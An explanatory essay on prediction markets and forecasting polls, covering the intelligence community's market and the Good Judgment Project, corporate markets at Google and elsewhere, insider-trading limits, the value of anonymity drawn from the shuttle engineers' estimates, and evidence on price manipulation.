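The market is best known for losing to amateur forecasters. Between 2010 and 2015, IARPA also ran a tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world events by polling volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put some of them in teams and gave more weight to those with good records. It called the top 2% each year superforecasters. In the popular account, these amateurs were 30% more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information.

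The claim began with a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius. The evidence for it comes from a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on the same questions. As technicalities and colleagues explain, the study supports a narrower claim, for three reasons:

- The winning forecast was not the work of superforecasters alone. It combined several dozen of them with thousands of ordinary participants, and a representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed in 2022 that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.
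- It came from the best of about twenty ways of combining the answers, and the researchers picked it once they knew the results. They replied that several others were within 2% of it, so this probably accounts for little of the gap.
- The two sides combined their forecasts differently. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market of its own, and that did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of its forecasters did notably worse.

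The gap therefore seems to have come mostly from how the project combined its forecasts. Its best method weighted people by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, then pushed the result away from 50%. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84%. Like multiplying odds, this push works better for people who have separate evidence than for colleagues who have all read the same report.

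The results also don't show how experts would compare with amateurs, because an analyst who specialised in the Horn of Africa could trade on the price of the rouble, and some participants may have treated the market as a break from their real work. Ciocca and colleagues state the result more carefully than most, as a margin of 25–30% over the government's classified prediction market. The result is still uncomfortable for the agencies, because members of the public without secret information did as well as cleared analysts when both groups traded, and better when a good formula combined the public's answers.

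A poll has another advantage for dissent, because it records each person's probability. If nine people say 70% and one says 5%, the organisers can see the outlier and ask that person why.

### Why the agencies did not use the forecasts

The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for bringing the prediction market's forecasts into regular analysis, then handed that responsibility back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. No other office took the market over, and its funding ran out in 2020.

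Samotin and colleagues sorted their interviewees' answers under five possible obstacles. Fifteen of the 25 gave answers classed as bureaucratic politics, including the lack of any professional reward for using the forecasts. Fourteen pointed to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and twelve to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Two mentioned difficulty of use, and two mentioned a lack of transparency. The differences among the top three are too small to rank them. The interviewers had also asked how to make new forecasting programmes last, which is a slightly different question from why this one failed. They found many of the interviewees through their own contacts.

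The interviews are more informative than the counts. One interviewee called the market "disruptive" because it gave everyone's view the same value, whatever their rank. Another thought that middle managers would fear a record of where they had been wrong. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman had encountered similar reluctance in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, where many people in the agencies resisted scientific measurement of forecasts and preferred to judge an analysis by critical review. Companies have run into similar resistance. The market made it easy for a junior analyst to contradict her superiors, but it also recorded who was right, so the people best placed to promote it had reasons not to.

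Others saw no use for it. One former analyst thought the traders were "people who were bored" and had no real jobs. Another interviewee said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That may be true of precautions a government would take in either case, but it cannot be true of every decision, and markets are good at showing disagreements of about 20 points. A more practical complaint was that policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. The market's forecasts were also awkward to cite under the agencies' sourcing rules, so using them meant extra work even for sympathetic analysts.

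Many interviewees thought one powerful supporter could have changed this. If a senior official had asked to see the crowd's forecast in the President's daily briefing, analysts would have had a reason to look at it.

Sixty per cent of them also favoured a rule requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. One argued that this would stop people from politicising and cherry-picking the analysis as it moved up the chain of command. Ciocca and colleagues, who seem to have drawn on the same interviews, found nearly everyone in favour of explaining disagreements, but some officials worried that compulsory citation would make analysis too rigid, and others expected analysts to treat it as a formality. Such a rule would have fixed the market's main weakness as a channel for dissent, because analysts could no longer have ignored a price that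 contradicted their report. It would also have given anyone who wanted to influence the report more reason to manipulate the price.

### The British version

Britain opened its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year the American market lost its funding. It is a prediction poll, with questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The platform ranks forecasters by accuracy and offers no prize. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and by November 2021 the total was 19,000.

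Ciocca and colleagues presented Cosmic Bazaar, the British platform, as a possible model for the United States, citing the diversity and anonymity of its forecasters. Their case rests largely on participation, but the American market had done at least as well on that measure. It averaged about 1,600 forecasts a month, even if its total is spread over the full ten years, compared with about 1,000 for Cosmic Bazaar. Many American analysts enjoyed forecasting, yet the agencies did not use the results. Ciocca and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the British platform and no example of a forecast that changed a decision.

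American officials also tried again in 2021, when the National Intelligence Council announced a new forecasting programme, later named INFER. Its public platform opened in February 2022, and two more were planned for government staff. The case for crowd forecasting still had to be made in December 2024, when *Collaborative Intelligence*, by Turan, Hickman and Barrett, once more urged the US intelligence community to use it.

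## Why do managers limit or close markets that bring bad news?

Senior managers have closed some internal markets after the prices pointed to trouble. Others, including the best-documented ones, fell out of use because few decisions depended on them and the employees who ran them left. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, because companies publicize new markets they are proud of but usually don't disclose when they drop one.

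### Four closures and a joke

In their 2013 draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote that they knew of four companies where senior management had shut down or limited a market after it forecast problems with a project. One project became such a public debacle that they expected most readers to know of it, but they could not name it. They give no prices or dates, and do not say whether the other three projects also failed. More than a hundred companies had run internal markets by 2009, so the four may be a small minority, but they may also be an undercount, because managers who close a market to keep bad news quiet are unlikely to publicize the closure.

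A senior executive at Google took bad news much better. For six quarters in a row, the company had set a goal of hiring someone to lead an important new team, and had failed. Employees had bet heavily against the hire. At a company-wide meeting, the executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then said that management had looked into the problem and made hard decisions about what kind of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter.

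The executive is unlikely to have learned anything new from the price, since the goal had already failed six times. The price probably worked by embarrassing the executive, because the whole company could see on the intranet how few people believed in the goal. Google might also have found someone that quarter without the market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to settle such questions by randomly choosing which of Google's goals would get a market. They dropped the plan after calculating that Google had too few suitable goals for them to detect anything but an implausibly large effect. Most companies have fewer goals than Google, so they would have the same problem.

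Readers of an essay on Google's markets pointed out in a Hacker News thread (*The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, posted by mfro) that the employees who had bet against the hire lost because the executives listened to them. Suppose the contract on the hire traded at 0.10. An employee who paid 0.90 for the opposite outcome gave a useful warning and lost her whole stake. After a few such losses, sensible employees will stop betting on anything that executives can still change, which is where warnings are most useful.

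One reader replied that traders allow for management's response. They may well, but that makes the price harder to interpret. If a project has a 10% chance of success without help and a 90% chance with it, and traders think help is as likely as not, the price will be 0.50. An executive who sees that price may conclude that the project doesn't need help.

Some companies have kept the market but hidden what it revealed about their managers. At a video-game company described in Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010), forecasts got worse with seniority. The company wanted to remain anonymous, as did many other customers of Crowdcast, which supplied the software. Crowdcast's chief executive, Mat Fogarty, explained that the results might "undermine the credibility of their awesome management". He had a product to sell, so the story deserves some suspicion, although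 telling executives that they forecast badly seems an unlikely way to sell it to them.

Microsoft also ran markets on whether software projects would finish on time. An internal Microsoft document lists the advantages and drawbacks of using markets for schedules, sales and external reviews. Sempere and colleagues thought the document was more honest than the academic literature, because academics have a motive to make their research look promising and seldom explain why they moved on to something else. They also warned that markets on schedules can undermine managers or produce self-fulfilling forecasts. A team that sees a market price implying a 20% chance of meeting its deadline may decide that working late is pointless.

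### Google's two markets

Google has run two internal markets, and neither seems to have been closed in anger. One, which employees called Prophit, opened in 2005. Google was proud enough of it to describe it on its public blog that September, comparing it with the company's search engine, which also gathers information scattered across many people (Google, 2005). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Prophit wound down because its founders left and nobody else really knew what to do with it. Sempere and colleagues likewise say that Google stopped using the market after its main advocates left.

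It is unclear when Google's market ended. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021), Google's own account, says it ran from 2005 to 2007. According to an AI-generated abstract of Dan Schwarz's later essay, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), Google abandoned it in 2011, and gambling law and politics had blocked a plan to open it to the public. Cowgill, one of the founders, stayed at Google until 2009, so the later date fits better with the story about departing founders.

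Schwarz, a software engineer, built the successor, Gleangen, in 2020, when the pandemic had made plans uncertain. By December 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. In Prophit's first two and a half years, about 1,500 people had made 70,000 trades. Anyone at Google could propose a question, and moderators rewrote vague ones. Successful forecasters won play money, badges and a place on a leaderboard. Schwarz and Taylor judged the forecasts on Gleangen's first 200 probability questions "fairly accurate".

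Gleangen, Google's internal prediction market, was popular, but the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no sign that executives paid it much attention. Employees used it most to predict when they would have to return to the office. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter familiar with the market compared it to Google's internal site for jokes and said that many bets were on questions such as whether Google would retire a product by a certain date. Most people used it casually, though a few were very enthusiastic.

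Gleangen seems to have kept running after Schwarz left Google in 2022. In Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), he still refers to it as Google's current market. It probably helped that Gleangen had more participants than Prophit and moderators to look after the questions. It may also have survived because executives have little reason to close a market that they do not read and that mainly helps their staff plan when to commute.

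In his 2024 essay, as quoted in the thread, Schwarz attributes the executives' lack of interest to the questions his team asked. The team asked whether Google would build a language model into Gmail by spring 2023, but executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would build one into Outlook. He concluded that forecasting a company's own progress means dealing with the "moral mazes" its managers face, and that forecasting competitors avoids nearly all of this. His advice is good for keeping a market alive but less helpful for correcting corporate optimism, since Google's employees were too optimistic about their own deadlines and too pessimistic about outside events.

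### Vague measures and convenient excuses

Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that managers may prefer a vague measure of their performance to a precise one, especially when they expect to disappoint. Without a market, a manager can describe a troubled project as on track until the launch, then blame bad luck. That is harder if everyone can see that in March, when the manager was still promising a June launch, the market price implied only a 25% chance of one. A manager who expects to succeed has less to fear from the price, so trying to close the market may be a sign that the manager expects to fail.

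Hanson's political explanation is that companies pursue goals they can't openly admit to, and a market makes those goals harder to hide. For example, members of a hiring committee say they want the best candidate for the company, but the person who volunteers to run it often wants a decent candidate who will also be an ally. A market on which candidate would perform best would expose the difference. Sempere and colleagues explain his argument by comparing such a market to a candid colleague with no social sense, who may well be right but whom nobody wants at the meeting.

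The main strength of this argument is that it explains why managers have shown so little interest in prediction markets despite their good accuracy figures. A 25% lower error would appeal to managers who only wanted better forecasts, but a more accurate market is more of a nuisance to managers who also need room for excuses. These managers need not be dishonest, because most people deceive themselves about their motives before they deceive anyone else. The four closures and the secretive video-game company fit this explanation well.

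Firm X is a partial test of whether fear of bad news explains these closures. Its employees forecast outside events, for which none of its managers could be blamed, and its markets ran for nearly five years. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that Hanson, commenting on Marginal Revolution's post about the study, said the companies in it had discontinued their markets. If that includes Firm X, even markets that posed no threat to anyone eventually closed, probably for some reason other than fear of bad news.

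The political explanation also has difficulty accounting for Google. Prophit displayed doubts about the company's goals to every employee for at least two years, and the only recorded response from an executive is a joke. Managers may have taken less offence because Prophit's prices were so optimistic. Prices without that bias would have contradicted managers' claims far more sharply.

The explanation that managers feel threatened is also hard to disprove, since a supporter can say that a manager who ignores a market is avoiding the same threat less openly than one who closes it. Separating fear from indifference would require comparing markets on managers' own projects with similar markets on outside events, and recording how long each lasted and who ended it. Nobody seems to have collected those records.

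### Did the managers already know?

Cowgill and Zitzewitz also consider the possibility that top managers knew about the problems before the market price reflected them. In that case, managers would have learned nothing from the price, and it would mainly have spread the bad news among the staff. Employees who learn that their project has a one-in-five chance of success may start looking for other jobs, which lowers the chance further.

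A company can benefit from its employees' optimism in other ways. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite one study in which overconfident truck drivers chose more training, and another in which overconfident employees chose pay schemes that rewarded high performance more steeply. In both cases, the overconfidence lowered the employer's costs. But a third study they cite found that overconfident chief executives made mergers associated with poorer returns for their shareholders. A company might therefore do best with optimistic staff and a realistic boss, but both see a market price posted on the intranet home page.

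But a manager who worries only about morale can hide the prices from staff and keep reading them herself. Closing the market entirely makes sense if she doesn't want the information either, or doesn't want anyone to be able to show later that she had it. It would therefore be most useful to know how many of the four companies closed their markets and how many only restricted them, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz do not say.

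### What was a better forecast worth?

Sempere and colleagues, the most careful of the sceptics, say they are much surer that companies fail to adopt prediction markets than they are of any particular reason. Their basic argument is that even an accurate forecast has value only if it changes a decision.

A hypothetical case shows how a more accurate forecast may often be worth nothing. A company must decide now whether to book an advertising campaign for a launch. If it books and the product is late, it wastes $2 million. If it waits and the product is on time, it loses $1 million in sales. Booking is the better choice whenever the chance of an on-time launch is above two-thirds. Suppose the official forecast is 90% and the correct figure, given by the market price, is 75%. The company should book either way, so the more accurate forecast gains it nothing. If the market price is instead 60%,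 and is again correct, booking has an expected cost of $800,000 and waiting $600,000, so using the market price saves the company an expected $200,000.

Most of the documented improvements over official forecasts were small, and small improvements rarely change a forecast enough to change a manager's decision. Sempere and colleagues add that many of the forecasts were on questions where little depended on the answer. A sales forecast does not increase sales, though it is very useful to a company like Ford that orders parts to match expected sales. A manager whose project is running late will probably try to catch up regardless of the market price.

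A company has to weigh these gains against the cost of its employees' time. If 20 people who earn between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, it costs between $1,000 and $40,000. Sempere and colleagues put Google's total wage cost between $50,000 and $15 million, with a best guess of $1.5 million, or about $5,600 for each of Prophit's 270 questions. Employees would have spent some of that time on side projects anyway, and the range is wide because so little is known about the true cost.

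Good questions are also hard to write. A good question needs a definite answer that arrives soon, has to concern something employees know about, and should matter to a decision that management hasn't yet made. Few questions meet all these conditions. mwstory argues in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that keeping players happy makes this harder. Players want a fair game with simple questions and watertight rules, so the organisers gradually choose questions that suit the game, and the company becomes more accurate about things it cares less about. Schwarz agrees that questions are a major bottleneck. He told Collier in *Behind the scenes* that most questions fail because they are too trivial, and that all good forecasters would give the same answer after half an hour of research.

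Sempere and colleagues suggest that a market could make decisions 20% better without anyone being able to see the difference during a short trial. The market then depends on a few enthusiasts who believe in it even without proof, and it ends when they leave. Hewlett-Packard apparently stopped using markets when its collaboration with Caltech ended, even though the forecasts had been slightly better than the official ones and no executive is known to have objected. The US intelligence market similarly lost its funding after no office would take it over.

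The public forecasting site Metaculus offers evidence from outside companies. Schwarz, who was its chief technology officer after leaving Google, writes in Asterisk that it has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. Few of those forecasts could have embarrassed a reader's boss, so office politics cannot explain why institutions ignored them. He now thinks that many people would rather ask an AI chatbot, even a less accurate one, because it can give reasons and answer follow-up questions. (Schwarz runs a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but policymakers had also complained that the intelligence market gave them probabilities without reasons.)

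Sempere and colleagues also argue that if markets were very useful, employees who changed jobs would spread the idea to other companies. Hanson could answer that they do take the idea with them, but find the same kind of managers at the next company. The spread of markets therefore does not show which view is right, but the way individual markets ended gives some guidance. Neglect explains what happened to the Hewlett-Packard and Prophit markets, and why Gleangen lacked influence, even if no manager felt threatened. It does not explain why some managers stepped in just after a market had forecast trouble. The two causes probably also reinforce each other, because nobody has a reason to defend a market against a senior manager's objections if nobody uses it for decisions.

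### When a price becomes inside information

A manager can also have a sound legal reason to limit a market. US law forbids employees to trade their company's shares on important information that the public doesn't have, and an accurate price in an internal market can be such information. In a conversation quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, gave the example of a planned acquisition. A small group knows about the deal and wants to know how likely it is to go through. If the company opens a market on it, everyone who sees the price becomes an insider.

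A market can create inside information that nobody had before. Suppose twenty engineers each know about a delay in their own part of a flagship product, and none of the delays would matter to an investor by itself. When the engineers trade, the price of a contract on an on-time launch falls to 0.10, and anybody who can see that price now knows something that would probably move the company's share price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that the company must then either restrict its employees' share dealing or tell outside shareholders about the problem early. This difficulty becomes more serious as the market works better.

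Google dealt with the problem by not running markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. Varian thought it was hard to find questions that interested the company but didn't reveal financially critical information. Firm X was privately owned, so it had no public share price to worry about.

The law gives managers a reason to limit who can see a price, but not to abolish the market. Senior executives already hold inside information and follow rules about when they may trade the company's shares. A company could run a sensitive market among people under the same restrictions, and Firm X's 57 traders show that a small group can produce good forecasts. A prediction poll could include many more people, because they can submit their probabilities without seeing the average, whereas traders in a market have to see the price. Employees would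 learn nothing new from taking part, and the company would need to restrict only the few people who see the average. A company that refuses even this probably has objections besides the legal ones.

Anthropic would face a harder version of this problem if it ran an internal market as a listed company. At Google in 2006, a delay to chat in Gmail made little difference to investors, so employees could bet on it freely. Anthropic's business depends on its models, and a delay to the next one could move the share price. An accurate staff forecast of whether a model will pass its safety tests before the planned release would be closer in sensitivity to a forecast of Google's advertising revenue than to one about Gmail chat. The problem is smaller for Google DeepMind, whose parent company has other large sources of income. Questions about harms many years away are less tied to the next quarter's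 results, but shareholders would still take an interest if Anthropic's staff put a high probability on such a harm.

The more awkward problem for management is early disclosure. Once a company has combined its employees' doubts into a single forecast, it may have to tell investors about it. Shareholders who later sue could ask why the chief executive sounded so confident when staff put the chance of success at 20%. A company that never asks its employees has no such forecast to disclose, so securities rules that protect outside investors can discourage companies from finding out what their employees expect.

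### Betting with strangers instead

Employees who want to bet on their company's plans can now use public markets instead of internal ones. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of accounts on Polymarket had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The bets added to suspicions that some of the people behind such accounts work at the companies they bet on, but no one can tell from the trades alone whether these four had inside knowledge or were lucky.

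Employees have a financial incentive to bet. The four accounts made an average of more than $3,000 within days, far more than the raffle prizes in Google's first market were worth to a typical trader. Bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million, according to a second report in The Information, so an employee could place a fairly large bet without attracting much notice.

Many companies had long prohibited employees from trading shares on confidential information, and by December 2025 more of them were responding by extending the prohibition to prediction markets. Such a rule is reasonable because an employee who bets on a secret release date takes money from people who could not have known it, and the price movement can reveal the secret to competitors.

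Public markets would be a poor substitute for an internal one. Schwarz found several dozen public markets on AI, with about $25 million in trading, on questions such as which developer would have the top model on a given date. He thought their quality was too low to help anyone make a decision. An employee who expects a safety evaluation to fail would rarely find a contract on it, and if she did, the rules would forbid her to trade. She could make that bet only in a market run by her employer, where she would have to trust that nobody would trace it back to her.

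## Does anonymity make employees' forecasts more honest?

Anonymity probably makes employees' forecasts more honest when they fear a manager's reaction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It doesn't correct sincere optimism or change employees' shares, bonuses or power over whether the project succeeds.

### Four ways to handle names

Companies use "anonymous" for arrangements that protect employees in very different ways. Suppose the official forecast gives a product an 80% chance of passing its tests, but an engineer thinks the chance is 30%.

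| Arrangement | Who can link the 30% to her | Track record | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named forecast | Everybody | Complete and public | Colleagues can ask for her reasons, and managers can blame her |
| Stable pseudonym | Nobody directly, but colleagues may guess | Complete, under the pseudonym | Colleagues can judge the record but not the person |
| Hidden from managers, known to an administrator | The administrator, and anyone who can make the administrator talk | Complete, but only the administrator sees it | The administrator can pay prizes and look for cheating |
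| Full anonymity | Nobody, if the group is large enough | None for individuals | None |

Real systems combine anonymity with ways to track individuals. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters hides economists' names but gives each of them a permanent identifier. Hewlett-Packard's traders used ID numbers in much the same way. At Google, researchers could link every trade to a desk and a manager, so the company could have too.

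Full anonymity reduces accuracy because the organisers cannot give more weight to people with good records. That weighting seems to have produced much of the Good Judgment Project's advantage over the intelligence analysts. The organisers can still score the group's average, but they cannot pay the winners. They also need single-use codes or something similar to stop people from answering more than once.

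Having an administrator keep the names avoids these drawbacks, but the engineer then has to trust a promise that hers won't be revealed. She will find that promise easier to trust if the administrator works for an outside firm whose contract forbids it to give the names to her employer.

### What the shuttle engineers wrote down

The space shuttle is a well-known case of staff and official estimates of a risk differing widely. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers at NASA, the US space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000. He published this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years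 and expect to lose only one.

In 135 flights, NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about one every 68 flights. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was about one in a million. Feynman was writing after the first loss, so a stricter test counts only the 110 later flights, with one loss. Even then, under the managers' estimate, the chance of losing any shuttle was about 1 in 900.

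Feynman (1987) later described how he collected some of the estimates. He had asked to meet without managers present with engineers who worked on the shuttle's main engines, but managers came anyway. After two hours of slides, he handed out paper and asked for the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers each wrote about 1 in 200. The one manager who answered wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then subtracted "epsilon", a mathematical term for a tiny amount, which he finally put at 1 in 100,000.

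The shuttle's final record cannot settle who was right about the engines, because they caused neither loss. The chance of 135 flights without an engine disaster is about 51% if the risk per flight is 1 in 200, and nearly 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record, if anything, slightly favours the manager's estimate. It does support the engineers' estimates for the whole shuttle, but not the engine estimates they wrote on the pieces of paper.

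This was not a test of anonymity either. The engineers wrote their answers in the same room as a manager, and Feynman then showed him what they had written, yet they were candid. Feynman had asked each of them for a number before they heard anyone else's, which any company could do. But he was also investigating seven deaths on behalf of a presidential commission, so the engineers may have felt safer than usual, or more obliged to be frank.

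Other engineers had been candid before the accident. The night before the flight, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching because the cold would stiffen the rubber seals, but their managers overruled them. Anonymity would not have helped, since the managers already knew what the engineers thought.

The engineers did not all agree, either. Feynman's appendix gives four estimates of the risk from the main engines:

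| Source | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so this comes to a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before counting the problems NASA already knew about.

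Rocketdyne's engineers were about 30 times more optimistic than Marshall's, although they presumably knew the engine at least as well. An anonymous survey would correct their estimate if they were protecting their employer, but not if they believed in their own work. Employees at any company who are asked about the safety of its product are in the same position.

Feynman offered the same two explanations for the managers: they exaggerated to secure government money, or they sincerely believed their figure because they had so little contact with their engineers. He later combined the two, suggesting that managers who had oversold the shuttle to Congress preferred not to hear about its problems so that they could keep making their claims with a clear conscience. If he was right, their optimism began as strategy and became sincere, and a secret ballot of managers would still have produced a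 failure estimate of about 1 in 100,000.

### Economists with and without their names

Professional economic forecasters are a closer comparison. *Business Week* used to survey them and publish their forecasts by name. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that they made more radical and significantly less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. He concluded that they were partly managing their reputations. Correctly predicting a recession may make a forecaster famous for years if no one else predicted it, but brings little credit if everyone did.

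*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the analysis on the Philadelphia survey and contradicted Lamont's result. The surveys' designs may explain both findings, most likely because only one survey is anonymous. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* points out that Lamont's forecasters had public track records, whereas the Philadelphia survey hides its forecasters' identities.

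This is suggestive, but the economists weren't randomly assigned to the two surveys, which may attract different people. The difference between the surveys is therefore not a reliable measure of how much naming forecasters changes their forecasts. Economists could also become sincerely overconfident with age, although that would probably show up in both surveys.

Reputation can also push forecasters towards the consensus, because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong along with everyone else. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, looked for this in the Philadelphia survey's forecasts of inflation and growth from 1981 to 2013 and found no good evidence of it, which is consistent with the idea that anonymity removes the motive. But he also showed that the usual tests can detect herding where there is none, for instance when some forecasters are slow to update,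 so some of the published evidence of herding may be an artefact of the tests.

These studies provide little evidence about fear of punishment, because economists seldom get into trouble for predicting slow growth, whereas an employee may well get into trouble for predicting that her manager's project will fail. Fear of punishment and the desire for recognition can distort forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose the official forecast gives a project an 80% chance of success, and two engineers privately think the chance is 50%. The junior engineer, worried about her next review, says 70%. Her senior colleague, who wants to be remembered for predicting the failure, says 20%. Their average is 45%, close to their private estimate, so a manager who looked only at the average would think that signing their names had done no harm.

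Full anonymity removes both motives. A stable pseudonym protects the junior engineer but may still tempt her colleague to exaggerate, especially if the company publishes a leaderboard and he can reveal his identity after winning. To measure the effect of anonymity properly, a company would have to ask all employees the same questions and randomly choose whose names managers could see.

### A $100 prize and a $20,000 loss

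Anonymity does not change what an employee stands to gain from the company's success. Prizes in Google's internal prediction market came to about $25 to $100 per active trader per quarter. An employee with $400,000 in her company's shares would lose $20,000 if the company announced a delay and the shares fell by 5%, which is 200 times the top of that range.

That comparison overstates her motive to mislead, because one forecast among many rarely changes a decision. Suppose she believes that a project has a 60% chance of finishing on time but tells an anonymous poll of 100 people 80%. The average rises by only 0.2 points. If that has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the announcement, it is worth $40 to her. If the company pays her $1 less for every 0.01 added to her Brier score, exaggerating by 20 points costs her $4 on average, because it raises her expected score by 0.04. She still gains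 $36 by exaggerating, but many people would give up that much to be honest. In a team of eight, the same exaggeration would move the average by 2.5 points and could be worth far more.

(The figures are invented, and they leave out sincere optimism.)

### Do the prizes have to be real money?

Small prizes do not seem to make markets inaccurate when the traders have no stake in the outcome. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls a contest to forecast more than 200 American football games. His play-money market NewsFutures competed against the real-money market TradeSports and 1,947 individual forecasters. NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth, nearly a tie.

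A founder of Hypermind, a play-money prediction market, reports that it was on average 16% more accurate than the real-money market PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair on four political upsets in 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote. Four events are too few to show that play money is better.

*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) provides the larger comparison, covering 1,141 Hypermind markets. After adjusting for the mix of topics, Servan-Schreiber found a Brier score of 0.119 for Hypermind, against 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. The markets covered different questions and periods, and Servan-Schreiber, who runs Hypermind, treats the comparison as only suggestive. Still, together with the football result, the comparison makes it unlikely that Google's employees were too optimistic simply because they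 were betting Goobles.

Hypermind never gives traders a second stake, so good forecasters gain influence over the years. Google's market prevented this by giving traders equal budgets each quarter, and that difference matters more than money. A company could copy Hypermind's rule using pseudonyms or a trusted administrator, but not with full anonymity, because points must stay linked to the trader who earned them.

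Unlike football fans, however, employees can have a financial stake in the outcome they forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz list both weak incentives and traders with ulterior motives among the problems of corporate prediction markets, and each makes the other worse. A $50 prize may be enough to get an honest forecast from a disinterested employee but far too little to get one from somebody whose bonus depends on the launch.

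### Pushing the price

An employee who wants a project to look healthy can buy contracts on its success and accept the loss. Early experiments suggested this would not work. In one by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), some traders earned extra if the market's price ended up high. The other traders knew which way the manipulators would push the price and adjusted their trades accordingly, so the price was no less accurate.

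In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave the manipulators greater advantages. Eight ordinary traders each received a private clue, correct two times in three, about which of two events would happen. The manipulators knew the answer, had plenty of cash and did not bear their trading losses. They earned money only when people watching the market made bad forecasts. They could destroy the information in the prices and mislead the watchers, although the bids and offers that nobody had yet accepted remained informative.

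Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, and ran only one session of each version. But an employee who bets play money and owns real shares is in a similar position to those manipulators, because her losses in the prediction market hardly matter to her. Giving all traders equal budgets would provide some protection against manipulation.

The evidence for the earlier, more reassuring result is also weaker than it seemed. That study used a market design from a 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder, and *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a much larger attempt to repeat the experiment largely failed. If such a market does not reliably pool what its traders know, a manipulator can do less damage to its accuracy.

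The best field evidence comes from 817 markets on the public platform Manifold. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) pushed the price up by 5 points in some markets, down by 5 in others, and left the rest alone. They assigned the markets at random, so their bets contained no information, and an efficient market should have completely reversed the price changes.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the raised and lowered prices |
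|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

More than half of the effect on the price remained after two months. Other traders seem to have treated the new price as information and adjusted their own views to it. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with an above-average number of traders, but only 17% in smaller markets. They undid 47% where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, compared with 23% elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

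These markets had 27 traders on average when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets, about as many as Hewlett-Packard's. A company's market would seldom have a public forecast to compare its prices with, so a small push might last even longer there. But Rasooly and Rozzi think their pushes lasted partly because they were small enough to look plausible. An employee who tried to move a forecast from 30% to 90% would probably attract attention.

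*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants acting as managers made too little use of market prices when they merely suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies as a result. Full anonymity invites that suspicion, because a manager who dislikes a forecast of 25% can blame it on a few malcontents and nobody can show otherwise. An administrator who knows the traders' names could check whether two people or thirty produced the low price, and report the number without identifying anybody.

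### Making the forecast come true

Employees can also change the outcome. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market on whether a project will meet its deadline, in which every trader can help or hinder the project. In the model, traders work towards the outcome they have bet on, and part of their effort is wasted because they are working against each other.

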